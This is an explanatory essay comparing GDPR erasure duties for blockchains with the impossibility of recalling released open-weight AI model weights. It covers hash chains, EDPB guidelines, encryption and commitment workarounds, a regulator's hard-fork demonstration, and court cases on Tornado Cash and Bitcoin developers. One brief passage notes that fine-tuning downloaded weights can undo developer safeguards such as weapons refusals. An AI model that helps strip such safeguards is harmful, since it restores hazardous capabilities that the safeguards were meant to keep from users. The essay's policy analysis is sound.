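# Deleting what cannot be recalled: erasure law, immutable ledgers and released AI model weights

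## Deletion duties, immutable ledgers and released model weights

The right to erasure in European Union data protection law lets a person require an organisation to delete the data it holds about them. It assumes that whoever holds a record can delete it, an assumption that blockchains and open-weight AI models challenge. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies, built so that nobody can alter an old entry unnoticed. An open-weight AI model is a trained model whose developer has put the file online for anyone to download. If someone later discovers that such a model can help its users make a pathogen or break into computer networks, the developer cannot get the copies back. Regulators and courts have worked on the ledger problem since 2018, and the model problem is more recent. How much the experience with ledgers helps with models depends on what exactly the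 law requires and how each technology stores its contents.

### The duty to erase

The rule is Article 17 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. It binds the "controller", the person or body that decides why and how to process personal data. Personal data means any information relating to an identifiable person, so an online identifier can count as well as a name. The controller must erase such data without undue delay in six cases:

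- it no longer needs the data for the purpose for which it collected them;
- the person withdraws the consent on which the processing rested, and no other legal ground supports it;
- the person objects, and the controller has no overriding legitimate grounds (against direct marketing, the objection alone is enough);
- the processing was unlawful;
- another EU or national law requires the erasure;
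- an online service collected the data under the special consent rules for children.

Under Article 17(3), the duty to erase does not apply to the extent that processing is necessary for freedom of expression and information, a legal obligation or public task, public health, or legal claims. It also does not apply to archives, research and statistics where erasure would probably make the work impossible or seriously impair it. These are all reasons to keep data, so none of them covers a controller that is willing to delete it but can't.

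Two provisions cover copies held by others. Article 17(2) applies when the controller has made the data public, as when a sports club posts its membership list on its website. If the club has to erase an entry, it must also take "reasonable steps", given the available technology and the cost, to inform other controllers processing the data that the person wants links and copies erased. Article 19 covers recipients to whom the controller has disclosed the data, such as an insurer that received the list by email. The controller must notify each of them of the erasure, unless this "proves impossible or involves disproportionate effort", and must tell the person who the recipients are if the person asks.

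Impossibility therefore excuses a controller only from informing others. Both provisions require the first controller to inform the others, but don't make it responsible for whether they delete the data. Since the GDPR doesn't cover purely personal or household activity, a private individual who saved the membership list for their own use is not a controller whom the club would have to inform.

### How a hash chain works

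Blockchains depend on hash functions, which turn an input of nearly any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same input always gives the same hash, and a tiny change to the input gives a completely different one. The only practical way to recover an input from its hash is to guess inputs one by one. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, gives examples for SHA-256, the function Bitcoin uses, in which the character "1" produces a hash beginning 6b86b273 and "2" produces one beginning d4735e3a.

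Each block in the chain stores the hash of the block before it. Here is a chain of three blocks, with invented four-character hashes in place of the real 64-character ones:

| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Anna pays Ben 5 | Ben pays Carla 3 | Carla pays Dan 1 |
| Stored hash of the block before | 0000 | 7c1e | b204 |
| Own hash | 7c1e | b204 | 59fa |
| Own hash once someone blanks out "Anna" | e93d | b204 | 59fa |

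After the edit, block 1 hashes to e93d while block 2 still stores 7c1e, and anyone who recomputes the hashes will notice. The editor can write e93d into block 2. But that changes the contents of block 2 and therefore its hash, so now the link to block 3 is broken. Rewriting block 3 as well makes the chain consistent again, with a different hash at its end. (In real blockchains the link runs through a block's header, which itself contains a hash of the block's contents. The effect is the same.)

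A single laptop could make this repair in no time, so the hashes alone only make an edit visible. Two other features make the repair hard. First, Bitcoin and many other blockchains accept a new block only with the solution to a puzzle. The publisher has to try number after number until the block's hash falls below a set target, which in practice means that it starts with enough zeros. In a demonstration by Yaga and colleagues, finding a hash with six leading zeros took 10.7 million guesses and 54 seconds on old hardware, and seven zeros took 934 million guesses and 78 minutes. Someone who edits an old block must solve the puzzle again for that block and every later one, while the rest of the network keeps adding more. Second, every full node (a computer that stores the entire ledger) still has the original chain, and when two valid chains compete, the nodes normally adopt the longer one.

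"Immutable" is a bit too strong a word for blockchains, which Yaga and colleagues prefer to call tamper evident and tamper resistant. A longer rival chain can replace the newest blocks. A party with more than half of the network's block-producing resources could replace older blocks too, though this takes more resources the further back it goes.

Who may add blocks to a blockchain matters a good deal for erasure. In a permissionless blockchain, such as Bitcoin or Ethereum, anyone may add them, often without giving a name. In a permissioned blockchain, an authority, perhaps one company or a consortium of banks, decides who takes part. It knows the participants, can revoke their access, and can require all of them to install a software update. A person who wants an entry removed from a permissioned blockchain can ask this authority.

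Participants can agree to change even a permissionless chain. If they adopt new rules that the old software rejects, the change is called a "hard fork". The best-known one took place in 2016, after an attacker exploited a flaw in the DAO, a program running on Ethereum, and took cryptocurrency worth $50 million. Holders of the currency voted, and a clear majority agreed to move to a new version of the blockchain that returned the money. The remaining users carried on with the old version, under the name Ethereum Classic. Erasing an entry differs from returning money, but it would need the same kind of agreement, and nobody could force dissenters to give up the old chain. The EDPB, the board of European data protection authorities, likewise warns in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) that a change may miss some copies.

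### Weights, open release and fine-tuning

A trained AI model is stored as a file containing a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights to improve its predictions. Anyone with the finished file and a powerful enough computer can run the model.

The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of access to AI models, starting with models that only the developer can use. People can use other models through an app or by sending requests over the internet, and some companies also let customers adapt a model that stays on the company's servers. In all these cases the developer can replace the model with a corrected one for every user at once. With an open-weight release, users download the weights and run them on their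 own machines, where the developer can't see what they do. These releases usually come without the training data and training code, so "open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source".

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the lag between the most advanced open-weight models and the best proprietary ones at only several months. A hazardous capability that first appears in a model on a company's own servers may therefore appear in a downloadable model before regulators have decided how to respond.

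People who download weights often fine-tune them, which means training the model further on a comparatively small amount of data. Fine-tuning is much cheaper than training from scratch and is a large part of why open release is useful. Bengio and colleagues give the examples of adapting models to minority languages and to medical note-taking. Fine-tuning can also undo a developer's safeguards, such as training a model to refuse requests for help with weapons.

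### Why knowledge in weights has no address

A blockchain entry sits in a specific block that anyone can look up, but a training record has no such location in a model's weights. In *Algorithms that remember*, an early paper connecting the right to erasure with trained models, Veale, Binns and Edwards (2018) pointed out that a model does not keep its training data organised by record. They saw two ways to erase an item. One is to remove it from the training data and retrain, which takes time, labour and energy. The other is to amend the finished model, which was rarely possible at that time. Someone who has downloaded only the weights can't use the first method because they don't have the training data.

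Model editing has since become a research field, and its results show that "no address" needs some qualification. According to *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026), language models store facts in a "distributed but partially localizable form". A model's recall that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, for example, depends disproportionately on a few components in its middle layers. The editing method ROME uses this to overwrite single facts, and its successor MEMIT can insert thousands in one pass.

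The trouble is that many facts share the same weights. Take a table of weights W that turns k, the model's internal representation of "the Eiffel Tower is in", into an output that leads to "Paris". In simplified form, an edit adds a correction to the table:

W′ = W + u·kᵀ

Here u is the change the editor wants in the output. For any other input x, the output now shifts by u times (k·x), where k·x measures how much x and k overlap. The shift is zero only if they don't overlap, and representations of related things usually overlap. A correction to the Eiffel Tower's location can therefore change what the model produces about its height, or about other buildings in Paris. ROME has no explicit mechanism to prevent this.

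*ALOE* (2026) uses the term "address problem" for the difficulty of deciding which internal states an edit should act on. If the choice is too narrow, the model gives the new answer to the original question but the old answer when the question is reworded. If it is too broad, the edit damages things it should have left alone.

Single facts are the easy case. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) notes that most editing research deals with them because they come in a clear unit of subject, relation and object. It remains open whether the findings carry over to other kinds of learning. A hazardous capability, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, is not a single triple, and it probably draws on much ordinary programming knowledge that people want the model to keep. Methods of "unlearning", which try to make a model behave as if it had never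 learned something, face this harder problem.

### One copy and every copy

To delete something that exists in many copies, someone must be able to remove the content from one copy, and the removal must then reach all the others. The difficulties arise at different steps for ledgers and for model weights.

Ledgers are designed to obstruct erasure, even from a single copy. A node's operator knows exactly where the entry is and can overwrite it like any other data on a disk, but the copy then fails the integrity check that makes it useful. A model file has no such check, so its holder can change any number in it and the model will still run. But the holder has no reliable way to tell which numbers to change, or to be sure afterwards that the knowledge has gone.

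Changing the other copies of a ledger is more feasible than its reputation suggests. Its nodes are in constant contact and already have a procedure for agreeing on a common version. Their operators also have a reason to follow the majority, because users on different sides of a hard fork cannot transact with each other. In a permissioned chain, the authority can require the update. Someone could therefore start a process to replace the old copies, although nothing guarantees that every one would disappear.

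People who have downloaded a model share no common procedure. They don't need each other to run it, and it works just as well on a machine that never goes online again. Bengio and colleagues observe that a developer can publish a corrected version but cannot guarantee that users will adopt it. Hosting platforms can take the file down, which is a real barrier for casual users, but a determined person can still get the model from a mirror (a copy hosted by someone other than the developer) or from anyone who kept the file.

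Incomplete removal is also likely to help more with personal data than with a hazardous model capability. If a club's old membership list survives on three obscure websites instead of three hundred, fewer people will come across it, which benefits the members and fits a law that requires reasonable steps. With a hazardous capability, the main worry is probably someone who would keep looking after finding a dead link, and one surviving copy may be enough for that person.

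## What regulators require of ledgers that cannot delete

Data protection authorities have never accepted that blockchains are exempt from the right to erasure, but they took almost eight years to set out what the users of a blockchain have to do. Most of what they ask for applies before any personal data goes onto the chain, and they offer much less to a person whose data is already there.

### From the first French guidance to the EDPB

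*Blockchain and the GDPR* (2018), published by the French data protection authority, the CNIL, was one of the first official statements on the question. Financial institutions and health organisations had been asking the CNIL for advice. It told them to consider first whether they needed a blockchain at all, and not to put personal data on one in clear text. It said that technical measures such as encryption could block access to an entry. These would not have "strictly identical effects" to erasure, but they would let an organisation "come closer" to what the GDPR requires. The CNIL did not settle whether that was close enough.

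A year later the legal scholar Michèle Finck examined the conflict in the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Blockchain and the General Data Protection Regulation* (2019). She traced it to the GDPR's assumptions that every piece of personal data has a controller whom the person can turn to, and that this controller can change or erase the data. Blockchains often violate both assumptions. Finck also blamed the law itself, because the meaning of "erasure" in Article 17 was unsettled. She declined to call blockchains in general either lawful or unlawful, since so much depends on how each one is designed and run. She thought regulators needed to provide guidance on how to apply the GDPR, but that the regulation itself did not need revising.

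The EDPB published such guidance as a draft in April 2025 and adopted the final version on 7 July 2026.

### What the final guidelines require

The EDPB's key statement, in paragraph 50, is that "technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance" with the GDPR. It took this sentence from its ChatGPT taskforce's 2024 report, so it had already applied the principle to an AI system. The reasoning rests on Article 25 GDPR, which requires controllers to consider data protection when they choose the means of processing as well as during the processing itself. An organisation that chooses a technology without a delete function therefore can't later use its inability to delete data as an excuse.

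In paragraphs 102 to 104, the EDPB says controllers must comply with erasure requests "by design". It concedes that deleting data stored directly on a chain may be impracticable, so controllers must make sure in advance that they can anonymise any personal data on the chain when someone asks for erasure. For this to work, the entry itself must not directly identify the person, and the controller must be able to erase any data elsewhere that would identify them by means someone is reasonably likely to use. The EDPB admits that this is difficult in practice and recommends other tools to anyone who doesn't need a blockchain's strong integrity.

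A controller may keep personal data only for as long as the purpose requires. In its guidelines, the EDPB does not accept by default that a blockchain's purpose includes preserving its whole history, which would make the data necessary for as long as the chain exists (paragraphs 78 and 81). Finck had treated this question as open. A controller that wants to keep data for the lifetime of the chain must show that this is necessary and proportionate, and document why. If it can't, it should not write personal data to the chain, unless it can effectively prevent anyone from identifying the people concerned. There is a narrow exception for information that has to stay public as long as the chain lasts, but the controller must first carry out an impact assessment (a formal study of the risks to the people concerned) and find that it has dealt with those risks.

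If nobody planned for deletion, the EDPB says in paragraph 63, compliance may require deleting the whole blockchain. Where deletion has to cover copies held by nodes or other parties, controllers should have measures in place to delete those too. This seems to go further than Article 17(2), which only obliges a controller to inform others of the request. A consortium of five banks could delete its whole blockchain, though doing so would be painful. Nobody could delete Bitcoin's, and the EDPB does not explain what a controller should do when deletion is impossible.

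Partly for this reason, the EDPB says in paragraph 40 that organisations should prefer permissioned chains and use another type only for well-justified, documented reasons. Even then, they should ask whether a blockchain is appropriate at all. The EDPB also advises against relying on consent if the chain offers no way to delete the data of the parties to a transaction, because people can withdraw consent at any time.

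The EDPB is clearly stricter than the CNIL was in 2018 about how long public keys and addresses can stay on a blockchain. The parties to a transaction appear under a public key, or an address derived from one, which works somewhat like an account number. Most chains can't function unless these are visible, so the CNIL accepted that they would remain for the life of the chain. The EDPB says that retention periods apply to them as well (paragraph 80). A shop that pays refunds to named customers in bitcoin would therefore have to justify leaving their addresses visible for as long as Bitcoin exists, or make sure that nobody could reasonably link the addresses to the customers.

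The guidelines cover only personal data, so they impose no obligations on a developer whose model turns out to have a hazardous capability. Their reasoning would still extend easily to such a case, because someone who publishes weights has chosen a means of distribution that rules out deletion and could be held responsible for that choice. But many organisations that wanted a blockchain could have used an ordinary database and lost little. A large part of the benefit of open weights is that users hold their own copy and can do as they like with it, so following the advice to use another tool would mean giving up much more.

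### Who is responsible when nodes take no instructions

Besides the controller, the GDPR defines a "processor", who handles data on the controller's behalf and under its instructions, as a hosting company does. People who run nodes on a public blockchain don't fit either role well. The CNIL focused mainly on the person who decides to put data on the chain, and said that this person is in many cases a controller because they choose both the purpose and the blockchain as the means. It did not regard miners, who assemble new blocks, as controllers. They would be processors at best, but a processor needs a contract with the controller, and a Bitcoin miner has no contract with the people whose transactions it puts in its blocks.

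According to the EDPB, whether operators are controllers depends on what they do (paragraphs 42 to 44). If they only check that transactions meet technical criteria, such as a maximum size, they may not be controllers. If they have a decisive influence on the purposes and essential means of the processing, they may be controllers, alone or jointly. On some public chains, operators take no instructions and pursue their own aims, for example when they select transactions for the next block or agree on a fork. The EDPB "strongly encourages" such operators to set up a consortium or another legal entity, which would then be the controller. They seem to have little reason to do so, since the main effect would be to give complainants an entity to pursue.

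The European Parliamentary Research Service study points out that making every ledger operator a controller wouldn't necessarily help people who want their data erased. The operators could erase an entry only by acting together, and some may see only encrypted or hashed data and not know whose it is. A person could therefore have thousands of controllers, none of whom can carry out an erasure request.

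The Spanish data protection authority, the AEPD, is less sympathetic to the operators. Its *Blockchain and the right to erasure* (2024) objects to the idea that nobody is responsible for the machines that act as nodes. People choose which chain to join, what software to run and which transactions to include, and they sometimes order the transactions to earn extra profit.

The AEPD also describes a 2008 case outside blockchains. A medical centre had leaked a file of highly sensitive patient data onto eMule, a network where users exchange files directly. The people who downloaded it acted on their own behalf, so the centre could not instruct them to delete it. The AEPD set up a team that searched the network for the file by its hash. It ordered the people within its jurisdiction to remove their copies and asked those abroad to do the same.

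This is closer to the situation of an open-weight model than any blockchain case is, because the holders had no shared procedure for updating their copies and didn't need one. A regulator could search for a model file by its hash in the same way, but would find only exact copies that someone was currently sharing. Fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the hash, and a copy on a disconnected hard drive wouldn't show up.

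### The 2025 draft and the objections to it

The public consultation in the second quarter of 2025 changed little in the EDPB's draft, and the passages on technical impossibility, retention and erasure are almost identical in the final version. The EDPB corrected some typing errors, replaced "identities" with "identifiers" where it meant public keys, and extended the glossary. It also added a reference to zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement, such as that they are over 18, without revealing the data behind it. These proofs can reduce the risks, but the EDPB does not treat them as sufficient by themselves.

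A new footnote covers EU rules on crypto-assets and money laundering, which require firms to keep identification and transaction data for at least five years after a business relationship ends. Respondents saw a conflict with the GDPR, but the EDPB sees none because the duty to erase exempts data that firms are legally required to keep. Firms can delete the data when the required period ends, unless another law prevents it.

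In its report on the consultation, the EDPB puts most of the remaining criticism down to misunderstandings of the GDPR or to matters outside its remit. The main objections and its answers were:

- Some respondents wanted to exclude wallet addresses from the notion of personal data. The EDPB refused, since an address is personal data if it allows someone to identify a person, even indirectly.
- Others argued that immutability takes precedence over the GDPR, or that decentralised chains are exempt from it. The EDPB lists both views as misinterpretations.
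- Several asked it to recognise particular cryptographic methods as full compliance, which it declined to do.
- Critics of the preference for permissioned chains got the reply that such chains make it easier to allocate responsibilities.
- The EDPB filed the complaint that the guidelines would "ban Bitcoin" under ideological objections.

The EDPB should have answered the complaint about Bitcoin more fully. The guidelines contain no ban, and an address that nobody can reasonably connect to a person isn't covered. But a business that deals with identifiable customers on a chain where it can't remove their addresses has few ways to comply, and the EDPB doesn't describe one that works. The law firm Slaughter and May also regrets that the final text gives no concrete example of a lawful use of a public, permissionless chain.

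The firm also notes the lack of guidance on when encrypted or hashed data counts as anonymous. The EU's Court of Justice had meanwhile ruled, in *EDPS v Single Resolution Board* (2025), that data stripped of names need not be personal data for every holder, because it can depend on whether that holder has reasonable means of identifying the person. An encrypted entry might then be personal data for the company that has the key but not for a node operator who doesn't. The EDPB states that encrypted personal data is still personal data. If the court's approach applies to ledgers, many node operators may have no duty to erase, and people seeking erasure could turn only to the company with the key.

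### Encryption and keyed hashing

Controllers can't count on deleting a ledger entry, so they mostly use substitutes that leave it in place but make it useless. They usually put data on the chain that means nothing without a second piece of information, which they store where they can destroy it.

A controller can encrypt a person's record, write only the encrypted version to the chain, and store the key on its own system. When the person asks for erasure, the controller destroys the key, which makes the record unreadable. Each person needs a separate key, because destroying a shared one would erase access to everybody's records.

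Destroying the key fails if anyone has copied it, which is a real possibility when business partners needed it to read the record. It also fails if someone breaks the encryption method. The EDPB warns that on a chain kept indefinitely, even perfectly implemented encryption "will be overtaken by time". A bank that learns of a weakness in the encryption of its own database can re-encrypt the records and delete the old versions. On a blockchain it can add a better-protected version, but the old one stays where anyone can try to decrypt it.

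Often the chain is used only to prove later that nobody has altered a record, and for that it can store a hash instead of the record itself. But personal data tends to be easy to guess. A ten-digit phone number has 10 billion possible values, so an attacker whose hardware computes a billion hashes a second can hash them all in ten seconds and see which result matches the entry on the chain. Storing an ordinary hash of a phone number is therefore hardly more private than storing the number itself.

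A keyed hash mixes a secret key into the input, which prevents an attacker from identifying the data behind a ledger entry by hashing guesses. The attacker would have to search the possible keys even to test a single phone number. A random 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 10²² years. A long random value, called a salt, has the same effect if the controller keeps it secret. To fulfil an erasure request, the controller destroys the key or salt along with the original data. After that, even the controller cannot check whether the entry belongs to a given phone number.

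Keyed hashes, like encryption, are vulnerable if someone has copied the key. They also leave one customer's entries visibly linked even after the key is deleted, because the same number hashed with the same key always gives the same result. If one entry contains a revealing detail, such as an unusual purchase, it may identify the customer in all the others. The EDPB asks controllers to prevent one person's existing and future transactions from being linked, which in this design means using a new key or salt for every entry.

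### Commitments and editable ledgers

A cryptographic commitment is like a sealed envelope. It fixes a value without revealing it, and its author can open it later to prove what the value was. A well-known scheme, published by the cryptographer Torben Pedersen in 1991, computes the commitment C as

C = gᵐ · hʳ mod p

Here m is the data, written as a number, and r is a random number that the controller keeps secret. The numbers g, h and p are public, and "mod p" means the remainder after division by p. Real systems use enormous numbers. In a small example with p = 23, g = 2 and h = 8, the value m = 5 and the random number r = 7 give the commitment 16. Only the commitment goes on the chain. To prove the value, the controller reveals 5 and 7, and anyone can redo the calculation.

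The pair m = 9 and r = 2 also gives 16. For every m from 0 to 10, exactly one r in the same range gives 16. Once the controller has deleted both the data and r, the 16 on the chain fits every possible m equally well. Cryptographers call this kind of commitment "perfectly hiding", because no amount of computing power can recover m from the 16 alone. A future breakthrough in code-breaking would expose encrypted entries, but not values hidden this way.

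A perfectly hiding commitment is the strongest of the substitutes, which is why the CNIL put it first. The CNIL was prepared to treat the commitment as anonymous once the controller had deleted the data and the random number. The EDPB agrees that what remains on the chain is then useless. The method still fails if the controller generates the random number carelessly, or if a business partner who once checked the commitment has kept both the number and the data. It also leaves the parties' public keys visible in the transaction.

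The guidelines are not entirely clear about which of these methods a controller may use. Paragraph 54 recommends keyed hashes and commitments when personal data has to go on the chain. Paragraph 104 advises against recording personal data there in clear text, encrypted or hashed form, and makes no exception for keyed hashes. A cautious controller would probably see commitments as the only safe choice.

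The same formula can also make a ledger editable. In the example, h is g multiplied by itself three times (8 = 2³), and anyone who knows this exponent, x = 3, can calculate the second pair from the first:

r′ = r + (m − m′)/x

(The calculation in this example is modulo 11.) For commitments, nobody may know x, because anyone who did could later claim to have committed to a different value. A "chameleon hash" deliberately uses this weakness. The ledger's designers hash the entries with the formula and give x to an authority. The authority can then replace the entry 5 with 9 and change r from 7 to 2, which leaves the hash at 16. The next block still contains the right hash, so the chain remains valid and nobody has to redo the later blocks.

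Whoever holds x can rewrite the ledger's history, including for reasons unrelated to data protection. Splitting x among several parties who have to cooperate reduces this risk. In the simple version, someone who has seen an entry both before and after an edit can also calculate x from the difference, though researchers have found designs that avoid this. The method cannot stop a node operator from keeping the old entry, which fits the chain just as well as the new one. According to the AEPD, the most popular blockchains have not adopted any of the proposals for editable ledgers. Adding an editing function to an existing chain with ordinary hashes would not make the entries already on it editable.

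### Keeping the data off the chain

The simplest solution is to store personal data in an ordinary database and put only a reference on the chain, such as a commitment or a pointer to the database record. The controller can then erase the data as usual. The EDPB recommends this for all personal data except the identifiers a transaction needs.

The drawback is that the blockchain no longer preserves the data. It can prove that a document is genuine only if somebody still has the document. The arrangement fails if the reference itself reveals something about the person, as a web address containing their name would, or if the operators also copy the database to every node.

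Developers can also overlook personal data that reaches the chain by another route. The AEPD points to smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain that run when someone calls them. A person's address can appear both in a contract's storage and in the receipts it produces.

None of these methods has a counterpart for open-weight models. They all work because the controller holds something back and destroys it later. Someone who runs a model on their own machine needs all its weights in usable form, so the developer can't hold anything back to destroy later. The developer could keep part of the model on its own servers and switch that part off if someone found a problem, but then the release wouldn't be open-weight.

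### Erasure by hard fork

If personal data is already on a chain in readable form, the participants' remaining option is to agree on a changed version of it. The hard fork after the DAO theft in 2016 is only a partial precedent, since the attacker's transactions are still in the chain's history. The AEPD adds that the participants had to improvise because they had no procedure for such an event.

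The AEPD wanted to know whether a fork could erase a person's data in an orderly way, and built a working demonstration. It set up a private Ethereum network with two validators, the nodes that approve new blocks, as virtual machines on a single Windows computer. It then created several user accounts and two smart contracts and carried out 19 transactions. Five of these involved an account whose owner was supposed to have asked for erasure. The procedure had four steps:

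1. A program searched a copy of the database for every trace of the account, including balances, receipts and the storage of the smart contracts. It overwrote the address with a row of a's. Where the account had sent a transaction, the chain contained no address but only a signature from which anyone could derive it, so the program overwrote part of the signature.
2. The AEPD built the altered records into a new version of the Ethereum software and installed it on both validators.
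3. The validators marked each new block to signal that they had adopted the new version. They counted the marks over the last five blocks.
4. Once marked blocks were in the majority, both validators replaced the old records in their databases at the same time.

Afterwards the network carried on as before. A program for browsing the chain could display only 14 of the 19 transactions, and the erased account showed a balance of zero, like an account that had never existed.

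The AEPD presents this demonstration as proof that GDPR compliance is possible on a blockchain. That seems right for a private chain, but the method depends on conditions that a public chain doesn't offer. The altered blocks no longer match their hashes, and the method works because Ethereum nodes don't constantly recheck old blocks. The validators also have to cooperate, which was easy in the test because one person filled all the roles. Users have to move any funds out of the account beforehand, since the procedure doesn't provide for them. The AEPD says that the demonstration is not ready for real use, and that failing to plan for data protection from the start is already a breach.

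Timing would be another problem. The GDPR gives controllers one month to act on a request, or three in complicated cases, so the AEPD suggests collecting requests and handling them together. That would mean four to twelve hard forks a year. Ethereum has had around twenty in ten years, and Bitcoin has introduced all its major updates without one. Anyone who kept the old version of a public chain could also compare it with the new one and see which records were removed.

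Open-weight models offer no such route, since their holders can ignore a corrected file and lose nothing by it.

### South Korea, Britain and China

The enforcement decree of South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act requires organisations to delete electronic files permanently and beyond recovery. Since 2022 it has contained an exception for cases where technical characteristics make permanent deletion very difficult, and organisations must then irreversibly anonymise the data instead. This is close to what the EDPB asks for, but Korean law explicitly accepts technical difficulty as a reason not to delete. The exception doesn't help with a name stored in clear text on a public chain, because nobody can anonymise that either.

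The British data protection authority, the ICO, has a more lenient concept, which is to put data "beyond use". It developed this for ordinary computer systems under an older law. As Pinsent Masons reported, the ICO was satisfied without deletion if an organisation met four conditions:

- it could not, or would not try to, use the data for any decision about the person or in any way that affected them;
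- it gave no other organisation access;
- it kept the data secure;
- it committed itself to deleting the data if this ever became possible.

The ICO's later guidance keeps the idea of putting data beyond use. *The right to erasure and the right to restriction*, written for law enforcement bodies, tells them to do at least this if deletion is not technically possible. The ICO's *right to erasure* guidance applies the same idea to backups that an organisation can't overwrite immediately. The European Parliamentary Research Service study says it might suit blockchains too, but that it is doubtful whether authorities in other countries would accept it.

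This approach could suit a permissioned chain, whose members can all promise to leave an entry alone. On a public chain, anyone can read the entry, so the condition about access fails unless the controller had encrypted the entry and has destroyed the key. Released model weights fail the condition for the same reason.

The rules on blockchain information services that the Cyberspace Administration of China issued in January 2019 aim instead to control content. Providers must verify their users' identities, keep logs for at least six months, and be technically able to respond at once when someone publishes, stores or spreads prohibited information. The rules do not specify how a provider should deal with an entry already on an immutable chain, and the provider may be able to do no more than block access to it. The duties fall on whoever offers the service to the public. Like the EDPB's preference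 for permissioned chains, this favours chains with an operator whom the authorities can find.

### A stop function, and no known fines

The EU has also tried to regulate the technology itself. Article 36 of its *Data Act* (2023) applies to smart contracts that carry out agreements to share data. Vendors must build in a way to stop or interrupt the contract, so that it doesn't keep running by accident. This has little to do with erasure, and the article even requires a way to archive the contract's code and past transactions when someone terminates it, so that auditors can check them later. The rule has applied since September 2025, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing it as part of a package to simplify digital legislation.

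A stop function makes sense for a smart contract because all its users call the same program on the same network. Each downloaded copy of a model runs separately, and its holder could remove a stop function.

There appears to be no public case so far of a data protection authority fining anyone for failing to erase an entry from a public blockchain. The EDPB's position on technical impossibility is therefore untested where it would matter most, against a controller who wrote personal data to such a chain years ago and now cannot remove it.

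## How courts treat code and copies that no one can recall

Regulators can tell organisations how to plan ahead, but courts usually see a dispute after the code is running or the copies have been made. They then have to decide whether they can still order anyone to act. Six cases show how they have done this, three about programs and currencies on public blockchains and three about personal data that spread from one website or company to others.

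### Sanctions on a program that nobody controls

Tornado Cash is a "mixer", a set of smart contracts on Ethereum that hides where cryptocurrency came from. A user deposits, say, 100 ether in a pool shared with many others, receives a secret key, and later uses it to withdraw 100 ether to a new address. Observers can see every deposit and withdrawal but can't tell which deposit matches which withdrawal. One user wanted to donate to the Ukrainian war effort without Russian hackers tracing the gift. North Korea's Lazarus Group also moved $455 million in stolen cryptocurrency through the pools, according to DL News' *Tornado Cash prevails in court as judge bars new sanctions*.

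Tornado Cash's developers could at first change its pool contracts. In 2020 they gave up that ability in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, and since then nobody has been able to alter or remove the contracts. In August 2022 OFAC, the sanctions office of the US Treasury, sanctioned Tornado Cash, including at least twenty of these contracts, and six users sued.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) allows the president to block "property" in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The users argued that a contract nobody controls isn't property. They lost in the district court but won in the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit. According to Judge Willett's opinion in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), property has to be something a person can own, and owners can normally exclude others from what they own. Nobody can exclude anyone from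 the pools. Even the sanctions had not kept the North Koreans out, because the contracts still worked for anybody with an internet connection.

The Treasury also relied on its own regulations, which count contracts and services "of any nature" as property. Willett replied that a contract needs two parties, and a user of an immutable smart contract has no second party to deal with. The district court had compared the pools to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to whoever puts in a coin. But the owner of a vending machine can restock it or unplug it, and the developers of Tornado Cash could do neither. Willett also concluded that the pools were not a service, since they involve no human effort. He saw them as tools that people use to provide one. He readily admitted that leaving uncontrollable technology beyond the reach of sanctions has drawbacks, and left it to Congress to change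 the statute.

The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on 21 March 2025, saying it had "exercised our discretion", as WorldECR's *Treasury lifts sanctions on crypto mixer Tornado Cash following legal challenge* (2025) reported. The same day, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Notice* (2025) to the district court declared the case moot. The users objected that the Treasury could put Tornado Cash back on the list. In late April the district judge found the sanctions unlawful and prohibited the government from enforcing them. DL News reported this as a ban on any new sanctions, while MLex's *Tornado Cash sanctions designation was unlawful, US judge rules* (2025) mentions only the existing designation. Under the narrower reading, the Treasury might try again with the parts of the system that somebody still controls.

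The law firm BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* similarly notes that many organisations behind decentralised networks keep some control over them, in which case the court's reasoning would not seem to apply. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* reports that some legislation requires such organisations to use upgradeable smart contracts, but that an upgrade function may bring the contracts back within reach of sanctions.

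Under *Van Loon*, developers can put a program out of the Treasury's reach by giving up control of it. The EDPB takes nearly the opposite view in its blockchain guidelines, which hold a controller responsible for choosing a technology without a delete function. The two positions are compatible because the US statute gives the Treasury power over things, while the GDPR imposes duties on people. Giving up control leaves a program without an owner, but the people who gave it up may still be liable. *Van Loon* did not decide that question, and the criminal cases against the developers went ahead separately.

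### A duty to patch Bitcoin

In England, Tulip Trading, a company that belonged to the computer scientist Craig Wright, tried to make the developers of four Bitcoin networks use whatever control they had over the software. Tulip claimed to own bitcoin worth about $4 billion and said that hackers had taken the private keys, without which nobody can move the coins. It wanted the developers to write a patch that would transfer the coins to a new address under its control.

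The developers all lived abroad, so Tulip first had to show a real prospect of winning. The High Court decided in 2022 that it had none. The Court of Appeal disagreed in February 2023 and allowed the case to go to trial.

The main issue was whether the developers were fiduciaries. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, has undertaken to act for someone else and owes that person loyalty. Lord Justice Birss's judgment in *Tulip v Van der Laan* (2023) built up the argument for such a duty in steps:

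1. Only people with the password to the official code repository can change the software, so the developers make decisions on behalf of everyone who owns bitcoin.
2. They therefore arguably must not use this power for themselves, for example by adding a feature that benefits them and weakens the owners' security.
3. Since nobody else can put a fix into the official code, they arguably also have to fix bugs that people report to them.
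4. This might extend to rescuing one owner's coins, once a court has decided who the owner is.

Each step goes further than the one before, and Birss acknowledged that the whole argument would be a significant development of the law. He didn't think it mattered that some owners would object to a patch, because trustees also make decisions that favour one beneficiary over another.

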